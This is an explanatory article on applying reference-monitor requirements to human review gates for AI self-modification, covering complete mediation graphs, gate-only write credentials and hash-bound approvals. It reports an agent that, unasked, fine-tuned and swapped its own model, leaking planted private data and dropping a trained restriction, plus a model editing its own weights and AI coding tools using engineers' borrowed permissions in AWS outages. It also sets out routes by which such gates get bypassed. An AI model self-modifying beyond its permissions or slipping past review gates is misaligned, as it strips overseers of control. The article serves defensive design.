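# Reference-monitor requirements for human review of AI self-modification

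## What is a reference monitor, and what is a review gate on self-modification?

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach data, another program or a device, and allows only what the security policy permits. The idea goes back to a 1972 US Air Force study, which set three requirements for the check: it must always run, the programs it governs must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Some AI systems can now propose changes to their own instructions, tools, memory or code. One safeguard, a review gate, holds each change until a person approves it. It is meant to control changes as a reference monitor controls access. Whether it can meet the 1972 requirements depends on how they are interpreted and which part of the gate they apply to.

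### Subjects, objects and policy

The Air Force wanted to run several levels of classified work on one machine, shared by users with different clearances or none. Anderson (1972), reporting for a panel of specialists in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, said that no commercial system was fit for this. The vendors had designed for a benign environment, with controls that limited the damage from accidents. The panel was worried about a user with a legitimate account, able to write and run programs, who deliberately tried to take over the operating system.

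Anderson describes what such a person may do in terms of subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can try to access a resource, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access: data, programs, devices, memory, and other subjects, since one program may be able to stop another. An operation is what a subject does to an object, such as reading, writing, or executing it. The policy is a table called the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations that an outside authority has allowed. If the cell for a payroll clerk and the salary file holds only "read", the clerk may look up a salary but not change it.

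The reference monitor is the abstract idea of something that compares every reference with this table. Anderson uses a separate name, the reference validation mechanism, for the hardware and software that do the comparing. The three requirements apply to this mechanism, which, unlike the abstract idea, has bugs and needs maintenance.

### The three requirements

Anderson requires the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Dropping these requirements one at a time shows why he needs all three.

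If a program under the mechanism's control can rewrite it, then even when the mechanism checks every access and analysts have verified every line, their verification covers only the version they examined. The study's second volume considers alteration by hand as well as by program, so the mechanism is also inadequate if an operator can quietly edit it.

Even if the mechanism's code is correct and nothing can alter it, a hostile program can evade it through any access route it doesn't check. Anderson concludes that if the mechanism must exempt some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify.

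The third case is the least obvious. A mechanism that nothing can bypass or alter may still be wrong, and it will then apply its mistake to every access. Nobody would know that the first two requirements hold either, because someone has to establish that the mechanism is always invoked, and failed attacks don't establish it. Anderson observes that when a "tiger team" hired to break into a computer fails, the system's security is unknown, though no known team had failed at the time. In his second volume, he states the requirement more strongly, equating smallness with being capable of proof. Engineers have since met that standard for a few small operating-system kernels.

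Anderson's worked example failed all three requirements. Honeywell's HIS 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, a form of reference monitoring. But the supervisor program, GCOS III, did input and output on users' behalf and mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor as the real mechanism would not have helped, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions at the time, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that it could not protect itself.

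Security engineers now call all the hardware, software and people whose failure would break such a system's security policy its trusted computing base. The 1972 study does not use the term but applies the same idea. It calls for compilers that are certified or whose output is checked independently, and for cleared, highly reliable staff wherever a system relies on ordinary commercial software. It also states the concept's assumptions, which include sound hardware, physical protection and positive identification of every user. Even a flawless mechanism will admit an impostor if the system has misidentified him as someone with clearance.

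### Four principles that bear on a gate

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles drawn from experience, because nobody had a method for building large systems without flaws. Four of them matter most for a review gate.

Complete mediation, the same requirement as Anderson's "always invoked", means the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when ordinary checks are easiest to forget. They also require a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They advise designers to distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed.

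Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. A mistake that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try improper paths. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is feasible only when there is little code.

Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. They favor it because its errors are easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists forbidden things tends to let something through, quite possibly without anybody noticing.

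The last of the four, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. For a review gate, this means at least that whoever proposes a change can't also approve it.

Anderson's standard is stricter than Saltzer and Schroeder's. For Anderson, a mechanism must have all three properties to count as secure. Saltzer and Schroeder say that their principles "serve best as warnings". They treat a violation as a symptom of possible trouble, and say the designers should show that they have dealt with it or that it is unimportant. A gate might therefore fail Anderson's standard and still do fairly well by Saltzer and Schroeder's.

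SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls, uses almost the same wording as Anderson. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the relevant entry, calls for a reference monitor that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough for complete analysis and testing, for whichever access policies the organisation specifies. But the entry marks the control "N/A" for every baseline, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so an organisation implements a reference monitor only if it chooses to.

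### From accesses to changes

A language model alone predicts further text from the text it is given and keeps nothing afterwards. It can act only through its harness, the software that runs its tool calls and keeps its settings, memory and permissions. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the harness with an operating system and judge its protections by Anderson's criteria. The five widely used agents they examined all keep a memory that outlasts the session and shapes later ones.

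An agent with such a memory can change how it will behave next week. Self-modification here means a lasting change that an AI system makes or proposes to anything that shapes its own later behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) describes a similar idea, in which agents modify "the conditions under which future outputs are produced". The definition includes a note that the agent saves and reads again tomorrow, even if the note looks trivial, but excludes a plan that disappears when the session ends.

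Self-modification is better defined by its effect than by a list of parts, because published lists disagree. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) write an agent as *A* = (θ, *p*, *T*, *K*), where θ is its model weights, *p* its system prompt, *T* its tool definitions and *K* its skills. A self-improvement step changes *A* into a new agent *A*′. The formula has no separate term for memory. Tallam's five layers include memory and weights but not the harness code, although changing that code can alter everything else.

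A review gate is the point at which a system holds a proposed self-modification until someone or something decides whether to deploy it. The 1975 paper has a precedent in its glossary, which defines a "prescript" as a rule that users must follow before they get access, so that a person can judge whether the access is needed.

Several systems described in 2026 have roughly this kind of gate, though they differ over who decides. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent proposes new behavioural rules for itself, and a program outside the agent lets a rule persist only if tests show that it fixes the original failure without doing too much harm elsewhere. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for users of a supercomputing centre, where human reviewers keep authority over every change that reaches production. The skill tool in *EvoAgent*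 (2026) lets the agent read skills and propose changes to them, but not write them directly. In Anderson's terms, this restriction is an entry in an access matrix. On Wang and Qi's platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills can go live once an automated verifier approves them, but a person must approve new weights.

### An agent that repairs a service

A company might run an agent to fix bugs in an internal service. The bug fixes change the service and go through the company's usual code review. But the agent may also propose changes to its own prompt, skill files, memory notes, tool list, harness code and fine-tuned weights. An engineer has to approve each of these changes before it takes effect.

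Suppose the agent's fixes keep breaking another team's module. The agent proposes adding an instruction to its prompt to run that team's tests before submitting anything. The gate holds the new prompt until an engineer reviews the changes and approves them. The gate then deploys the new prompt, so the agent that handles the next bug has the added instruction.

The terms of 1972 carry over as follows.

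| Anderson's term | In the example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The agent, as currently deployed |
| Object | The agent's own deployed configuration |
| Operation | Deployment of a changed version |
| Policy | No change takes effect without an engineer's approval of that change |
| Outside authority | The engineer |

The reference monitor model fits self-modification well, but not perfectly. Writing to a file doesn't change Anderson's payroll clerk. In self-modification, the object determines how the subject behaves, so each deployment changes the subject that will make the next request. Anderson's definitions allow for this because they count subjects among the objects, but the column for subjects in his example matrix is headed "other subjects", and he doesn't discuss a program rewriting itself.

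Anderson assumed a malicious user with full programming ability, and the bug-fixing agent certainly has the programming ability. Wang and Qi set adversarial agents aside and deal only with the ordinary failure of admitting a bad change. A company may be right to think its agent is harmless, but Anderson's requirements are stricter because they are supposed to hold even if the company is wrong.

### The enforcement part and the decision part

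"The gate" in this example includes both a program and an engineer. The program is the enforcement part, which holds the proposed change and releases it only on a valid approval. The engineer is the decision part, who reads the change and judges whether it should go ahead. In other systems, a verifier (an automated check, such as a test suite or a second model acting as judge) does this instead.

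Computer security has long separated making access decisions from enforcing them. NIST distinguishes a policy decision point, which computes access decisions, from a policy enforcement point, which carries them out. The Open Group, an industry standards body, likewise has enforcement functions request decisions from decision functions. In both schemes, though, software decides by evaluating rules, which is different from an engineer reading a proposed change to a prompt.

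Anderson's design needed very little judgment at the moment of access. People had already exercised that judgment when they cleared the users and filled in the matrix, so the mechanism only had to look up a cell. Anderson therefore distinguishes the authorization mechanism, which represents what each user may do, from the reference validation mechanism, although both belong in the security kernel, the protected core of the system. A review gate requires judgment during each request, because nobody can fill in the cell for "deploy this new prompt" until the prompt exists. Once the engineer approves the prompt, the approval works like a new matrix entry that is valid for one change, and the enforcement mechanism only has to look it up.

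The enforcement part must be able to wait so that the engineer has time to judge. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for the actions of AI agents. It points out that a monitor that can hold an effect and release it later can enforce strictly more properties than one that can only release or refuse, which must decide at once based on the events so far. Holding a new prompt is much less awkward than holding a live action such as sending a payment, because the old prompt still works in the meantime.

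All three requirements make sense for the enforcement part of the gate, which may be a short program that compares a held change with a record of approvals. They make less sense for the engineer, whom no analyst can test completely. They also don't specify what the engineer should look for or which changes need a second signature. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposal for controlling high-risk AI actions, similarly treats a reference monitor as something that takes its policy as an input and does not determine which approvals that policy should demand. The engineer is still in the trusted computing base, because if she approves a harmful prompt, an enforcement part that meets all of Anderson's requirements will deploy it.

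## Can every self-modification be made to pass through the gate?

Anderson's "always invoked" requirement means that every self-modification must pass through the review gate before it takes effect. A company can meet this requirement for a list of components chosen in advance, if only the gate can write to them, but not for everything the agent might write today and read tomorrow, because that includes nearly all of the agent's work. The hard part is therefore deciding what belongs on the list and finding out whether anything on it can change without passing through the gate.

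### What the list has to contain

Coding agents work on code and are also made of it, but the definition of self-modification still separates changes to the agent from changes to the code it works on. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also distinguishes them by whether the effect lasts into later tasks.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model joined to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A company setting permissions needs a finer division, so the table below lists nine routes by which an agent can change its later behaviour. The numbers are Tallam's scores for visibility and reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1, which Tallam calls heuristic and gives for only three routes. The other entries are judgments based on how systems usually store each component.

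| Route | How visible is a change? | How easily can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Very: a reviewer can compare the old and new text (1.00) | Easily (0.95) |
| Memory notes | Partly: the notes are readable but their influence isn't (0.55) | With difficulty, since later notes build on earlier ones (0.35) |
| Weights | Hardly at all, except through behaviour (0.15) | With great difficulty, on Tallam's scoring (0.10) |
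| Skills | Very for written instructions, less so for any code they include | Easily, if the company keeps old versions |
| Tools | The description is readable, but the service behind it may change separately | Easy to remove, though its past actions remain |
| Settings | Very, if anybody looks; a one-word change can matter a lot | Easily |
| Scheduled jobs | Poorly: there may be no sign of one until it runs | Easy to delete, though its past actions remain |
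| Harness code | Readable, but long | Easily, with version control |
| Choice of model | The new name is visible; the difference in behaviour isn't | Easily, while the old model is still available |

Tallam combines the scores into a "governance load", *g* = *μc*(1 − *r*)/(*o* + 0.05), where *μ* is how often the component changes, *c* how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* its reversibility and *o* its observability. Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61. Weights score 0.90 and the prompt only 0.02, although Tallam assumes that the prompt changes most often. The inputs are illustrative, so the ranking isn't a measurement. It's still a reasonable warning to a company that gates only the prompt, which is the easiest component for an engineer to read and probably the one that least needs a gate.

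The reversibility score for weights seems too low if it refers to the weights themselves. A company that has kept a copy of the old weights can restore them exactly, and Tallam lists such checkpoints among the available controls. It is harder to undo whatever the agent wrote into its memory while the new weights were in use. By the time somebody reverses one change, its effects have spread to other components, which Tallam calls a ratchet.

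Tallam tested the ratchet on a small scale. A GPT-4.1 mini model with a self-description that favoured careful answers responded to five ambiguous workplace questions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. Tallam then replaced this description with one that favoured decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under it, and restored the original description while leaving the memories in place. A second model scored the answers for decisiveness. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and the new memories, but fell only to 5.4 after the original description was restored, so 3.4 of the 5.0 points, or 68% of the shift, remained.

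A follow-up with two other models measured, without a judge, how far the answers had moved in meaning. Nearly 80% of the movement remained after the description was back to normal. But this is weak evidence for a ratchet, because the "memories" couldn't have carried anything over from the edited description. They were 50 generic technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared beforehand. Tallam accepts that the follow-up can't separate the effect of a lingering memory from the ordinary effect of giving a model different text.

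In discussing the next experiment, Tallam notes that if the weights haven't changed, restoring the description and clearing the memory gives the model exactly its original input, so its behaviour returns to what it was, apart from random variation. This is more useful for a gate than either ratio because it means rollback works if it covers every component that changed. The company has to know which components changed, and it can rely on the gate's records for that only if every change went through the gate.

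Weights need extra caution because training is no longer the only way to change them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment where researchers at six US universities gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own weights and switched off its training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight reported sessions under that protocol, and three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* covers related work in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a far smaller model and raised that model's score on a maths test sixfold. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher not involved in the work, thought Astra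 could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people.

These are early results on easy cases, and nobody has independently replicated the self-editing experiment, but they are enough to show where the gate should go. A direct edit to the weights file would bypass a gate on the company's fine-tuning service, whereas a gate on loading any weights file would apply however the file was changed. The list should therefore name the things that can change rather than the methods of changing them.

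### When the agent and the application share a model

A gate may also miss a change because nobody recognises it as a self-modification. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes such a test by the AI security lab Irregular. A coding agent running on Alibaba's open-weights Qwen model maintained an application that translated ordinary English into a made-up query language. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to make sure the application handled their queries, and mentioned that the agent had full shell access, so it could run any command its account allowed.

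The agent could have repaired the application's code, but it fine-tuned a new model and replaced the old one with it. Since the agent ran on the same model as the application, it also replaced its own model. Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification" and reserves the term for cases where nobody has explicitly asked the agent to train or deploy a model.

The swap had side effects that were not apparent from the request. Irregular had planted six fake private details in the fine-tuning data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including an API key and a home address. In another test, the replacement model lacked a restriction that the testers had trained into the original.

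There was no gate here and the agent used only the access it had, so no check failed. TechRadar doesn't report the number of runs, so it isn't clear how often agents do this. Irregular designed the setup so that the two systems shared one model, but a company that hosts its own model to save money may well use it for several purposes. The company's change log would show the agent's action as an update to the application, and a gate that holds only changes labelled as changes to the agent would let it through. The gate has to hold changes based on what they affect, which means somebody must have recorded that the two systems share a model.

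### Complete mediation on a graph

A graph makes the requirement precise. Each node is a person, program or file that can hold a change or pass it on. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first can alter the second or supply it with content. The agent is the start node, and the agent's next session is the end node. The gate has complete mediation if every path from start to end goes through it.

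The test deletes the gate and every arrow into or out of it, then checks whether the end is still reachable from the start. If it is, any remaining path between them bypasses the gate. A standard search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so a computer can easily handle a graph with many thousands of arrows.

For the agent that fixes bugs in the internal service, a simple version of the graph has six arrows:

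1. *Submit*: the agent sends a proposed change to a queue.
2. *Hold*: the queue passes the change to the gate.
3. *Release*: the gate writes an approved change to the configuration folder.
4. *Load*: the harness reads the configuration folder when the next session starts.
5. *Note*: the agent writes to a memory file while it works.
6. *Recall*: the harness reads the memory file when the next session starts.

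The company intended memory notes to go through the gate too. But suppose the harness came with its own note-taking feature, and nobody turned it off. Deleting the gate removes the *hold* and *release* arrows. The *load* arrow remains, but nothing from the agent can reach the configuration folder. *Note* and *recall* also remain, and together they lead from the agent to its next session, so the gate fails the test.

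Whether the gate passes depends on the end point chosen. If the company had chosen the configuration folder, the gate would have passed, because the memory file isn't in that folder. The proof would have been correct for the folder but wouldn't have covered the agent's memory.

The company could close the gap in three ways. It could send notes through the queue for an engineer to approve one by one, but she may quickly tire of that. It could remove *recall*, so that notes last for only one session, but it would lose most of the benefit of having them. Or it could let a program at the gate approve notes of a fixed kind, such as the location of a test file, and send only the rest to the engineer. All three satisfy complete mediation, which requires the gate to check every change but doesn't specify how strict each check should be.

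An arrow represents something that could happen, even if it never has. An agent with full shell access therefore has an arrow to every file its account can write to. This makes an accurate graph messier than the diagrams companies draw of their own systems, which tend to show the routes the companies expect changes to take.

Some arrows are also easy to overlook because they carry content rather than permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping two graphs, one for who has delegated authority to whom and one for where information comes from and where it can go. An email inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and its messages may contain instructions from strangers. In the example, *note* is a permission and *recall* is a flow of information. Someone who reviewed only the permissions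 would find that the agent may write to a notes file, which sounds harmless, and might well overlook *recall*.

But once information counts, it is hard to say where the graph ends. A later session may read the agent's comments on bug reports, and will certainly read some of the code the agent edits in the internal service. On a strict reading of the definition, each comment or edit is a lasting change to something that shapes the agent's later behaviour. If they all had to go through the gate, the engineer would be approving everything the agent wrote.

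A language model receives prompts, code and comments as text and can follow an instruction in any of them. Separating instructions from data, which is sensible for most software, therefore works less well here. A more workable distinction is between what the harness loads into every session and what the agent may look up. The company can gate the first kind and rely on other controls, such as ordinary code review, for the second. It should then claim complete mediation only for the components on its list. By Anderson's rule about exemptions, an unchecked bug tracker then belongs to the trusted computing base, whether or not the company meant to trust it.

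### Why new tools reopen the question

The test result applies only to the graph as it was when tested, and agents acquire tools quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that act on systems rather than only read from them.

Adding one tool may open many paths to an agent's configuration. Suppose ten programs, including the agent, can write to a shared drive, and nothing important reads from it. Somebody then installs a tool that copies files from the drive to the configuration folder. All ten programs can now change the agent's configuration, though nobody gave them new permissions. Whoever approved the tool may not have known which programs could write to the drive.

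Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that there's a limit to how well anyone can predict such effects. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman started with an access matrix like Anderson's and added a fixed set of commands for changing it. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells, then performs a series of basic steps, each of which adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. Their "safety" question was whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

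"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible system, whether a right can leak into a cell of the access matrix that did not already contain it. The proof shows how to make the matrix imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Subjects represent the squares of the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on them, and creating a new subject lengthens the tape. Each command carries out one step of the computation. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can predict for every machine whether this will happen.

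The question is decidable for more limited systems. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed this for systems in which each command performs only one basic step. It is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, because there are then only finitely many matrices to check, though checking them may take too long to be practical. Soon afterwards, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder described a system, now known as the take-grant model, in which rights spread only by a few fixed rules. An algorithm can answer the question for this model in time proportional to the size of the graph of rights, even though subjects can create new subjects.

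The theorem rules out a single method that works for every system, but someone may still be able to show that a particular system's gate is complete. An agent that can install tools, start other agents and pass permissions to them looks close to the general case, but the company only has to analyze one system, which it can also simplify.

The simplest way is to put the operations that alter the graph behind the gate. If the agent can't install a tool, start another agent or change a permission without approval, the graph stays the same between approvals and the deletion test is enough. A program can rerun the test whenever someone proposes a new tool and show the engineer any path the tool would open. This adds little work, because a new tool is already on the list of self-modifications. This approach doesn't help when a tool's remote service changes without any action by the company.

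### Letting only the gate write to production

The strongest remedy is for the company to give only the gate a credential that can write to the deployed configuration. Every path to that configuration must then pass through the gate, even when the agent gets new tools, as long as none of them comes with its own write credential. The company therefore doesn't have to trace every path that leads away from the agent. Somebody only has to check the deployed configuration's column in the access matrix and confirm that no row except the gate's permits writing.

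*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a way to do this for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, such as firewall rules. The agent has no credentials for changing production systems. It submits a proposal to a separate admission service, which signs a certificate if it approves. The broker, which corresponds to the enforcement part of a review gate, then compares the request with the certificate. It refuses if the operation, target or details differ, if the certificate has expired, been used before or been revoked, or if the live system has changed too much since the approval.

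If everything matches, the broker obtains a temporary credential for that one change. The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon's credential service allows. On Kubernetes, the agents' accounts can read and propose but cannot create, update or delete protected resources. On Amazon's cloud, an organisation-wide rule blocks high-risk changes by every identity except the broker's. Some limits, such as the exact port a firewall rule may open, are too specific for the cloud provider's permission system to express, so the broker enforces them by passing the request through its own proxy.

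He and Yu tested the prototype on nine kinds of bad request or malfunction, with 1,000 cases of each, and it let none through. It typically added 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud. An engineer's review takes at least minutes, so this delay would not matter for a gate on self-modification.

These tests are good evidence that the broker refuses what it should, but no evidence that every change reaches it, because in all nine scenarios the request had already come to the broker or one of its own checkpoints. He and Yu also offer a proof that an agent can't change production without a valid certificate. For an agent that avoids the broker altogether, the proof assumes that no agent holds production credentials and that the cloud provider rejects everyone but the broker. They state this assumption plainly, starting in the abstract. Their approach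 replaces a question about all possible paths with one about how permissions are configured, which is a large improvement. But someone still has to go through the permissions, and He and Yu warn that this is complex work in an organisation with older systems.

Google uses a related idea for its own software. Borg runs programs across Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization for Borg checks a program when someone asks Borg to start it. The owners of a service set its policy, which may require that a second person has reviewed the source code and that Google's trusted build system produced the program from it. This is meant to stop a single employee from running unreviewed code that can reach users' data. The owners can also have the check report violations without blocking them, which gives Google complete mediation but no enforcement.

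Google's check controls what can run, whereas He and Yu's broker controls who can write a change. For an agent, the equivalent of Google's check would be a harness that won't start a session if any component lacks an approval. This would keep unapproved weights from running, whether the agent had trained them or edited them directly. A careful company would probably want both controls, since each covers mistakes in the other.

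Neither the credential nor the harness's checks cover the memory file if it stays on the agent's own disk and the harness doesn't treat it as a component. The company has to move the file behind the credential or include it in what the harness checks.

A company can also remove a route, so that there's nothing to review. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes an agent that can rewrite its whole repository, including its instructions, its tools and the code that organises its tasks. The program that runs the agent sits outside the repository. That program sets the model, the amount of reasoning, the generation settings and the limits on run length, so the agent can't change these by editing its own files. The agent's activity records and the grading of its work are also outside the repository. This closes the route through the choice of model and much of the route through settings, but it also rules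 out any improvement the agent might have found there.

### Looking for paths that nobody drew

The deletion test can't find an arrow that is missing from the graph. Linux developers had much the same problem in the early 2000s. The Linux Security Modules framework lets an administrator add a security policy to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Programmers insert calls to the policy, known as hooks, by hand before sensitive operations. The kernel has a great many such operations, and if a programmer forgets a hook, that operation runs without a policy check.

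In 2002, Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger checked the hooks with CQUAL, a program that looks for inconsistencies in how code handles different types of data. They marked important kernel objects as "unchecked" until they passed a hook, and specified that sensitive operations accept only "checked" objects. CQUAL could then report each place where an unchecked object might reach a sensitive operation. The researchers found several potential vulnerabilities and demonstrated that one was exploitable. In a companion study, they ran the kernel, recorded which checks accompanied which operations, and looked for operations whose checks didn't fit the usual pattern.

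Both methods would also work on an agent's harness. Its developers could mark each component "unreviewed" until the gate releases it, and restrict the functions that start a session to reviewed components. The analysis would then flag the *recall* arrow, because the memory file arrives without passing the gate. The running version, which is even simpler, would record every file the harness opens at the start of a session and look for any without approval. On the example system, this would find the memory file on the first day.

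The Linux work also relied on somebody specifying which operations were sensitive, so the analysis couldn't find a missing hook for an operation nobody had thought of. An agent with shell access would make this limitation worse. The agent decides what to read as it runs, so no analysis of the harness code alone can list everything that will influence it.

Developers do miss routes. In a security bulletin, Amazon's cloud division reported a gap in its coding agent, Kiro (AWS, 2025). Kiro has a human confirmation step, a check that coding agents often attach to individual tools. The step didn't cover certain actions involving settings files, so complete mediation failed on that route. On August 1, 2025, Amazon released a version that requires confirmation for these actions in supervised mode. The fix is sensible, but it covers only the route that somebody noticed.

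### Emergency overrides and borrowed permissions

He and Yu acknowledge that because their broker is a mandatory gate, no agent can change anything if it fails. They therefore include a "break-glass" path for emergencies, in which an authorised operator signs an override. The broker checks the signature and the emergency policy, makes the change, sends an alert and keeps a permanent record. He and Yu say this doesn't weaken their proof, because the agents have no access to the emergency credentials.

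Even if the agent's credentials don't let it change production directly, it may still do so through the operator. During an outage, the agent may diagnose the fault and draft the repair, and a tired operator may sign whatever it drafted, putting the change into production without the usual review. Saltzer and Schroeder were right to extend complete mediation to recovery and maintenance, and a company running the deletion test should include its operators as nodes.

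A gate on self-modification needs overrides less than a gate on infrastructure does, because the agent can keep using its old prompt during an outage. The emergency to plan for is a bad change that the engineer has approved and the company must remove immediately. The enforcement part can keep the previous approved version and restore it on request without a new review, so that rollback also goes through the gate. This is safe only if the earlier approval applies to that exact version and the rollback covers the memory the agent has built up since then.

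Permissions that an agent borrows from a person are harder to notice than an override. Early in 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had been involved in at least two outages at AWS. The main one, in December 2025, lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Amazon had treated the tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions. In both cases, the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would have. A senior Amazon employee, quoted in The Stack from the same report, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

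Amazon disputed much of this in a published reply. It said the December disruption was extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to view their spending, and that the claim of a second AWS event was "entirely false". It blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, as GeekWire also reported. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

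An anonymous source reported the second outage, Amazon flatly denied it, and the published accounts don't settle the question. Both sides agree that in the December event, the engineer's permissions let a change through too easily. The agent still matters, even though Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change by hand, because an agent with an engineer's permissions can use all of them at any hour and much faster than the engineer would.

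The incident involved a change to a service, not to the agent itself, but the same mistake would defeat a review gate. If the bug-fixing agent runs under the engineer's login, and the engineer can write to the configuration folder, then the agent can too. The graph then has an arrow straight from the agent to the folder, so the deletion test fails even without counting memory files or new tools. The agent needs its own identity, with fewer permissions than the person it works for.

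Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an agent gets access. If it applies only to people, an agent that already has an engineer's permissions could still make the change without a second approval.

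## Is the change that was approved the change that is deployed?

A gate that runs on every proposed change can still let an unreviewed one through if nothing ties the engineer's approval to the exact files that the gate deploys. Suppose the bug-fixing agent's new prompt is waiting in a queue. The engineer reads and approves it at nine, somebody edits it at eleven, and the gate deploys the edited version at noon. The log shows a submission, an approval and a release, in that order, and the deletion test finds no path around the gate, but nobody has reviewed the prompt that is now running. Anderson's "always invoked" requirement has failed because the gate deployed a different change from the one it checked.

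### The gap between check and use

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks something, which then changes before the program acts on the result. The exploitable flaw that Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger found in the Linux hooks was of this type. In ordinary software, the gap between check and use often lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so an attacker needs good timing. With a human reviewer, the gap may last for days, and a colleague fixing a typo can change the file in the meantime.

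Saltzer and Schroeder advise distrusting remembered checks, and they add that if authority changes, the system must update the results it has remembered. A review gate has to rely on a remembered result, the engineer's approval, so it must detect when that approval is out of date. The proposal or the live configuration may have changed since her review, or she may have moved to a job in which she no longer has the right to approve anything.

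### From proposal to deployment

The usual way to detect a changed file is to use a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, in this case 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of an industry specification for protecting software between its author and its users, points out that without the second property, someone could make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get the first reviewed, and use the second. It therefore calls for functions like SHA-256 and gives the older SHA-1 as an example of one that lacks this property.

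A sound approval has seven steps:

1. *Freeze*: the gate copies the proposal to storage that the agent can't write to. Any later revision counts as a new proposal.
2. *Hash*: the gate computes the hash of the complete new configuration and notes the hash of the configuration it would replace.
3. *Show*: the gate displays the frozen copy to the engineer.
4. *Sign*: the engineer approves by signing both hashes with a key that only she controls. The signature carries an expiry time and works once.
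5. *Fetch or rebuild*: when the time comes to deploy, the gate obtains the artefact, meaning the files or program that will actually run.
6. *Compare*: the gate hashes the artefact and the live configuration and checks both results against the signed values.
7. *Deploy or refuse*: if everything matches, the gate deploys the change. Otherwise the old version stays in force.

Suppose the agent proposes adding the line "Run the billing team's tests before submitting a fix" to its prompt, and the hash of the resulting configuration begins with 3fa9. The engineer signs it. That afternoon a colleague adds "unless the fix is urgent" to the copy in the team's repository, which the company deploys from. The addition may be well meant, but an agent that considers most fixes urgent would hardly ever run the tests. The hash of the edited configuration begins with b71c, which doesn't match the hash in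 the approval, so the gate keeps the old prompt and sends the edited one back to the engineer as a new proposal.

Companies often deploy from repositories and package stores that many people and programs can write to. The comparison catches a difference wherever it arose, so the company doesn't have to trust every system that handled the files. If the gate always deployed its own frozen copy, the colleague's edit would never have reached production, and the comparison would look redundant.

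The engineer also signs the hash of the old configuration, because two changes that are harmless separately can combine badly. One engineer might approve the line about the billing team's tests while another approves removing the tool that runs them. Each change makes sense for the configuration its reviewer saw, but together they leave the agent with an instruction it can't follow. If each approval includes the hash of the configuration it modifies, the gate will reject whichever change comes second until someone has reviewed the two together. The drawback is that changes have to go through one at a time.

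One-time approvals need a special rule for rollback, because otherwise the gate couldn't restore last week's good version in an emergency. Making approvals permanent would let someone use an old but genuine signature to bring back a prompt that the company had withdrawn as harmful. The gate could instead keep a list of past versions that remain acceptable, and remove a version when the company withdraws it.

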